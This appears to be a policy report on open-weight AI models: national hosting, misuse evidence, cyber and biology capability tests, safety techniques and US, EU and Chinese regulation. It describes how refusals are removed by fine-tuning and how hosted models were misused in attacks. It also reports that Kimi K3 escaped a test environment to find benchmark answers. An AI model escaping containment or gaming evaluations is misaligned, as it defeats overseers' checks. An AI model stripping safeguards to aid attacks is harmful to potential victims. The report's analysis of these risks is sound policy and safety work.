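Researchers need computing power that lets them see inside a model. Ordinary hosts do not sell it, but researchers can share it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project run widely used open models and give researchers free access to the models' internal calculations. A small public installation of this kind could serve all of a country's universities. Adapting a model to a language takes more GPUs, but only for a limited time, so a state can rent them or use a research computer between other projects.

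Of these benefits, independence most clearly requires machines under the state's control. A government that relies on several hosts is protected if one fails, but an order covering every host in one country could stop them all at once. Storing a copy of the weights costs almost nothing. But after a shutdown like the one on 12 June, the copy would be useful only to a government that already had GPUs to run it, because many other customers would be looking for capacity that same evening.

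## What open release risks: misuse, removed safeguards and publication that cannot be undone

Any government or criminal group that stores a copy of a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer or a foreign regulator decides. The clearest harm from open models so far is sexual abuse imagery. In hacking tests, the best open models have trailed closed ones by several months. Much less public evidence exists on what open models add to biological risks.

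### What the developer can no longer do

A company that runs a closed model can see how people use it, ban accounts, correct the model for everyone at once and switch it off. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets. Monitoring limited the damage, but the group had already broken into a few of them. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no developer would have seen its requests.

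A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic obeyed the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June by switching both off, because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Had the weights been public, the same order could have stopped hosts subject to American law from offering the models, but not people who already had copies from using them. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

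Many people use open models through a host, which can still watch for misuse. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that got its commands from a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Hugging Face can block an account used this way, but it cannot stop an attacker who moves the same model to a private server.

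### How easily refusals disappear

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed them from the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests and kept its general abilities. Most users would not have to do this themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards.

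A model's refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to what people will later get it to do. Some open models barely refuse even before anyone modifies them. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that many companies that publish models have built in few significant guardrails. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government testing bodies, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety.

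People get around the safeguards on closed models too. When the company running a closed model learns how they do it, it can block the method for all its users, whereas the developer of an open model cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

### What the cyber tests show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to people with some technical background to those that call for ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

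The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps without help, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and cannot always tell why a model gets stuck. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

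The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Opus 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. On a real network, so many attempts would probably set off alarms. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert, so it makes attacks look easier than they are.

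The joint assessment of Kimi K3 added ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The leading American models' average score, rounded to 76% in the table, comes from The Decoder. The third column counts the tasks in which a model could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Exploits that ran any code (of 41) | Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | Complete network attacks (of 10) |
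|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | – | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models (closed) | 76% | 20 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. The testers concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access.

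An open model with much stronger exploit skills followed within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the open model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could be chance. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

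GLM-5.3 performs less well in longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, AsiaOne reports. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. One open model nearly matched those jumps in building exploits within about four months.

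### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Open models have probably passed that baseline too, since they generally trail the best models by less than a year. But AISI did not measure whether they have, and it warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

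Answering questions is also easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology laboratory tasks, one group with language models and the other with only the internet. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished the main sequence that the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are weaker than the best open models today.

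OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, discussed below, tested an open model's biology skills directly, but public evidence of this kind is rare. A government deciding whether a strong open model is dangerous in biology would have to commission its own tests, and might have good reasons to keep some results secret.

### Documented misuse

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child abuse images. The foundation has observed that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the output. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, although these totals do not separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones.

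Image and video generators are often small enough to run on a home computer, while the language models a government would choose for a national assistant need a server. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people misuse those language models. But the figures do show that some offenders deliberately look for models nobody can monitor.

There is little public evidence about the misuse of strong open language models. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert considers this evidence against calls to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a major attack. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model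 an attacker used. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers had used its service, whereas Z.ai would have no such records from a private copy of GLM-5.3.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend comparing a model with search engines, earlier models and other technology, and then assessing how well current defences would work. They found that research on the misuse of open models was generally insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

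Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its latest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. By this measure, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. A version that Moonshot trained with that material left in solved 90.5%, so publishing it would have raised the highest score among open models.

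This method's weakness is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before, every developer can call its own increase minor, but attackers end up 63% more effective. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing attackers' effectiveness after each release with their effectiveness on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026.

#### What defenders gain

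According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, supporters of open release argue that bad actors will get strong models anyway, and that everyone else can use open models to defend themselves. Some evidence supports the second claim. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can run the same search, even without a place in a closed developer's programme for defenders.

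Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone fixes it and users install the update. An attacker may need just one unpatched flaw. But a software company can search its code before selling the product, before any attacker has seen it. It is hard to say in general which side gains more, and the answer probably differs between a browser that updates itself and a hospital scanner that runs the same software for ten years.

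Defenders are worse off in biology. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic worried that capable models might let someone quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, but its point about timing does not depend on who makes it. A vaccine needs trials, factories and distribution, and a better model speeds up only some of that work.

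#### Whether capability is the bottleneck

According to 4o4-ai's summary, Lambert also argues that someone who downloads a model's weights still needs computing power and tools to reproduce what the model can do in practice. For cyberattacks, computing power is a fairly low barrier. GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight B200 GPUs, which rents for about $56 an hour at November's prices, and commercial hosts sell single runs for far less.

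Other parts of an attack are harder to obtain. AISI's test gives the model initial access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to find a way in, avoid detection and turn the break-in into money or useful secrets. A criminal gang that already does these things could use a strong model to attack many more targets, but a teenager with the same model would lack most of these abilities. A release can therefore increase some people's ability to cause harm much more than others', and an average across all users would understate the risk from those it helps most.

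### Why a lag of a few months matters

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, an open model, arrived about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. People who downloaded it could not exploit flaws that developers had already fixed on systems where users had installed the fix. The delay did not protect organisations that learned of a flaw late or could not update their systems.

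How much each month of lag matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/4.7) times as long as open ones can. That factor is 2.4 to 4.4 for a lag of six to ten months, and 1.8 to 2.8 for a lag of four to seven months. On this rough calculation, defenders with closed models have lost some of their advantage in capability as well as some of their time. Newer models have since improved faster than AISI estimated, which would make each month matter more.

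Distillation and better access to chips shorten the lag. Closed developers can lengthen it by giving defenders access some months before the public, and open developers can lengthen it by testing models for longer before publishing them. Faster patching doesn't change the lag, but it lets defenders fix more vulnerabilities in that time.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep offensive AI capabilities away from malicious users. Preparing makes sense even if they are wrong, because criminals can also misuse closed models. The case for relying on the lag between closed and open models is much weaker in biology, because a few months can be enough to fix a browser but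 is far too little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Technical ways to make release safer

#### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on data filtered to remove text on topics related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those topics than unfiltered ones but did as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which had usually failed after a few dozen training steps.

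But the researchers found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool supplies. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many weights as the models they tested, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows about related subjects.

Moonshot's result suggests that filtering works less well for hacking. Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81%, but the older K3 had scored only 33.3%, so the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement. Writing exploits draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove all of a model's ability to write exploits without making it worse at programming. Moonshot ran the test itself, and the reported figures don't show how much further training would restore the lost ability.

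#### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another idea, modular training, is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part before release. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues tried a version of this on a model with 254 million weights, using ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier removal method. Restoring the knowledge would therefore cost more, but a well-funded group could still afford it. In its July statement, Anthropic described its more recent research on modular training with the company AE Studio as promising but gave no results.

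Hedlin proposes that the United States develop stronger safeguards for open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing matters because attackers can choose any available model. If five open models are strong enough for an attack and only four have excellent safeguards, attackers will use the fifth.

#### Testing a worst-case version before release

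Since others will modify a published model, its developer can learn more by testing a version modified for harm than by testing the one it plans to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

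This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals, and it measures marginal risk fairly directly. But it covers only the methods the testers thought of and could afford. People will find better ways to fine-tune and equip gpt-oss in later years, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if those methods make it dangerous. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the test and made the release decision. An outside laboratory could run the same kind of test before the next release if the developer provided the weights early enough and waited for the results.

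All three approaches have drawbacks for the developer. Filtering can weaken useful skills, modular training is still experimental, and a serious worst-case test requires skilled staff and delays the release. A company competing to publish the strongest open model has a reason to skip these measures when its rivals do.

### Whether open models are the main danger

On 24 November 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that open-weight models are not the immediate danger (danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*). Its author, who works for a company that serves open models, sees the biggest danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors until nobody can control them. danielms thinks current open models are not intelligent enough for this and cannot work alone for long enough, and that laboratories behind the frontier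 lack the computing power that AI research needs. The leading companies have that power and internal systems far ahead of anything the public can download, and danielms thinks their lead is probably growing. danielms therefore calls for a halt to frontier development and considers a ban on open models unnecessary.

The argument is persuasive about self-improvement. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind public models, and the companies' internal systems are further ahead than that. A company can also run many copies of its best system on AI research before outsiders know it exists, and banning downloads of K3.1 Pro would not prevent that.

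However, the argument holds only while open models stay behind. If frontier development continues and open developers keep following it, they will eventually publish models as capable as today's internal systems. By then, the leading companies may have learned to control such systems by monitoring them, limiting their access and shutting them down, but they couldn't do this to copies that strangers run on their own machines. Halting frontier development, as danielms wants, would limit what open developers could copy. If governments don't halt it, they will have to decide what to do about open models while frontier models keep improving.

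People can also do serious harm with a model that cannot improve itself. GLM-5.3 already builds working exploits, and a model would not need to do AI research to help someone make a biological weapon. Released models can also be unruly, as internal ones can. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Moonshot can train its next model to behave better, but anyone who has K3 can keep running it.

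Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the company to first make the model available to the public for at least 90 days, which would narrow the gap between internal and public systems. As AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model publicly certainly shouldn't let that model build its successor.

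Patel's rule could work without publishing any weights. If users found a dangerous flaw during the 90 days, the company could fix the model or switch it off, which it could not do after an open release. But the rule might also let open developers start learning from each new model's answers sooner, which would give defenders less time before an open model caught up.

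## How governments encourage, require or restrict release

A government has the most influence over an open release before it happens. It can pay the developer to publish, relax the developer's legal duties, require tests or forbid publication. Once the weights are public, it can act only on the companies that host them and on the supply of computing power. A state that just wants a strong model for its own cluster can license a private copy instead.

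### Paying developers to publish

South Korea gives GPUs to the developers in its national model programme and requires them to publish model weights in return. The programme has produced SK Telecom's A.X K1 and LG's K-EXAONE, which anyone can download. If a contract like this does not specify which version must be released, when, and under what licence, a developer can comply by publishing a small or outdated model and keep its best one for paying customers.

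The European Commission attached a looser condition to its Large AI Grand Challenge, which in 2024 gave four companies 8 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. The winners had to either release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so they could keep their weights private. Tilde, a Latvian company, did more than required and published a model for European languages, with 30 billion weights, under a licence that allows commercial use.

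Governments can avoid much of this conflict by funding a non-profit, which usually has no closed product to protect. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science.

Hedlin proposes that the US government make an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product that does not exist yet. Governments and charities have used one to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The US government would set performance and safety targets, pay only when an American laboratory delivered an open model that met them, and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times the highest estimate of what the computing for Apertus was worth. A fixed benchmark target could also be out of date before anyone reached it. A target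 set as a maximum lag, such as six months behind the best closed model on the day of delivery, would stay meaningful for longer.

Hedlin also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open models when an agency would benefit from customising and hosting a model itself. The Department of Energy already promotes such models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. A purchasing preference needs little new money, but the discounts that agencies get on closed models would work against it, and an agency that hosts an open model has to pay for GPUs and engineers.

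### Lighter duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires less paperwork from developers who release their models openly. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives this requirement if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or if, like Llama's, it makes very large users ask for separate permission.

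The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

6 × active weights × training tokens

For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active weights, so it would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot probably did, since Alibaba had already used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025. Above the threshold, developers of both open and closed models must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft, though protecting the weights has little point after they are published.

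Less paperwork saves a company very little compared with the cost of training, so it is unlikely to persuade one to publish. It mainly helps universities and small developers that would have published anyway. The rules are hard to enforce for models above the threshold. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but the order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

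A European ministry should also check whether its chosen model's licence excludes the EU. If it does, the organisation that builds the model into a European service counts as the model's provider under the guidelines and takes on the developer's duties.

### Publication in exchange for legal protection

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving this protection only to companies that publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute, a conservative think tank, argues that American open releases are now one-offs, so software developers cannot plan around them and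 start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

The proposal would cost little public money and would tie publication to a safety test. But a company could decline the protection, and nobody knows how much the laboratories would give up for it. Congress would also have to define "capable", or companies could qualify by publishing their smallest models. Publication also makes distillation easier, because anyone with the weights can generate unlimited training answers without an account that the developer could close. Publishing only older models would reduce this problem, since competitors would gain less from distilling them.

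If a US law ordered private laboratories to publish their weights, the companies could demand compensation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government could avoid most of that dispute by making publication a condition of funding or legal privileges.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes making release depend on safety, but with several tiers of openness instead of a choice between open and closed. A rigorous risk assessment would determine how much of a model the developer could open.

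### The American debate of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days the press reported that the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models. According to Lawfare, officials were weighing whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's best model.

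The Entity List restricts what others may export to a company. Adding Moonshot to it could therefore cut the company off from American chips and software, but it is much less clear that this would stop anyone from using weights Moonshot had already published. Making hosts liable would affect American customers more directly, because many use open models through a host.

On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter compares open weights with open-source software and argues that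 they lower costs and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Nvidia's version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips and cloud capacity that these models run on.

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two closed laboratories as wanting more scrutiny of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)).

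Anthropic replied on 27 July that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Dario Amodei, who wrote the statement, argued that a ban on use by American businesses would miss both of Anthropic's main concerns. It would not stop criminals from downloading the models, and it would not stop the Chinese government from training a more powerful model in secret for its army. Amodei asked for three other measures:

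- tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company would gain commercially. Its argument against a ban is still sound, because a criminal group would ignore a rule written for businesses. Mandatory tests are more promising, but Americans could still download untested models published abroad. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

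Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares bans to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says the industry campaign "overshot its mark". It argues that developers of open models, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

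Testing remains voluntary under federal policy. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up an evaluation process in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order says its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

In November, the US government restricted access to computing power. The Commerce Department's press release (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, BIS (2026)) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on rented chips. The rule included none of the bans discussed in July, but it could affect public assistants in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it added licence requirements for advanced chips going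 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own Nvidia cluster may therefore need US approval, while an American cloud company could import the same chips under the exception and rent them to the ministry.

### Why control fails after publication

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule did not apply to "published" weights. A company therefore needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer, but not to release it publicly. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

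The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 was a private letter to Anthropic, according to Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk. The letter worked because Anthropic held the weights. If the weights had been published, the government could not have shut the model down by ordering a single company to do it.

Khawam concludes that export controls on open models can still work, but only at the right points. The earliest is before release, when the developer has the only copy. In the United States, requiring a licence at this stage could conflict with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. There is a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to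 decide quickly and to prove their case in court if they wanted to block a film. An AI agency under the same rules could delay a dangerous model for some weeks, but would need evidence to stop its release.

After release, a government can put pressure on websites and hosts. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove a file. But Alibaba put the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site, so removing them from Hugging Face would leave the ModelScope copy available. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a good home graphics card, without any host.

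Controls on hosting and computing power are more effective for very large models. K3.1 Pro needs a large server, so most people who want to use it must go through a company that a government can regulate. A cloud company can check who rents many GPUs for a long time, but it usually can't see which model a customer runs, and a criminal may need only one server for a few hours.

A ministry running K3.1 Pro for millions of people would need hundreds of GPUs, public contracts and staff, so it would be far easier to regulate than a small criminal group. A badly designed restriction on hosting could therefore end the public service and leave most of the misuse in place.

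### China's draft export controls

China has more power than any other country over the supply of strong open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, though it had not done so by August. In Webster's view, open models benefit China because they spread Chinese technology, help start-ups attract investors, and let others supply the computing power for users whom Chinese companies could not serve themselves. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests might lead the government to stop these releases, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state watches domestic networks closely.

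In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a three-level system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

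On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of controlled technologies with 23 new entries for AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked models.

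The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). GLM-5.3, which is good at finding flaws, is already public, so foreign users could presumably keep it. The exemption would not cover a successor that Z.ai had not yet released, and the provision for simpler licensing suggests that releasing one might need approval.

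The controls would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not access through an API. A foreign government could therefore pay to use a model running on a Chinese company's machines, but might be unable to get a copy for its own cluster. A state would need that copy to keep conversations within its borders and protect itself from a shutdown.

The interim rules do not seem to have stopped publication. Companies have had to register certain transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after that date. The final list could still be stricter, and one release is little evidence of how the ministry would treat a model that is better at hacking.

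### What restrictions would mean for states that use open models

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American security think tank, calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. If Beijing did shift, governments would keep the models they had stored but could lose their main source of stronger ones. Amazon's Ergo and other American models would then matter more, as would American decisions about publishing them.

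Without open-weight releases, national model projects would lose a base to build on. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Denmark's Danish Foundation Models, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Few suppliers are available, and Meta has described one of its models as unsuitable for open sourcing "in its current form".

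If America banned Chinese models, a government that bought tokens for one from American hosts would have to find hosts elsewhere. A government with its own cluster could keep running the model, but if the Treasury sanctioned the developer, American suppliers and foreign banks might refuse to handle payments for support for the model. Using free weights involves no such payment, unless the licence requires one.

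A government's restrictions also encourage others to seek independence. After the US order on Fable 5, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Uren reports, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open models to keep control of their own future. But CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

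The cheapest precaution is to store strong models from several countries, with their licences and serving software. The compressed files of K3.1 Pro fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive. Keeping a second model ready for residents costs more, because engineers must test it on the country's languages and benefit rules whenever either model or the rules change.

### Getting a strong model without publication

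A state can run a strong model without everyone else getting the weights. Under licensed hosting, the developer gives the state or its contractor a private copy of the weights under contract. Under delayed release, the developer first sells the model as a closed service, then publishes the weights months later. The table compares these routes with immediate publication and with buying access through an API or subscriptions.

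| Route | Who can run or use the model | Control of misuse | Risk of theft | What the state keeps if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate public release | Anyone with enough computing power | Hosts can block users, but nobody controls private copies | None, since the weights are public | The model, for as long as it has GPUs |
| Delayed release | The developer's customers first, then everyone | The developer controls it until publication | Lasts until publication | Nothing before publication, then the model |
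| Licensed hosting | The state and the people it serves | The operator can filter requests and close accounts | Grows with each additional copy | The model, if the contract and the technology allow it |
| Bought access | Customers the developer accepts | The developer can block users or withdraw the model | Limited to the developer's and its partners' machines | Nothing |

AI companies have tried delayed release several times. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four stages between February and November 2019 while it watched for misuse. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk called the company's best model of the previous year.

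Residents using a chat service would lose little if a model's weights were released nine months after the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was nine months old in November 2026 and still had a higher Arena rating than Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic had published its weights that month, governments would have had a better model for conversation than the leading Chinese ones. They would probably have gained less for long agent tasks, where models fall behind much faster.

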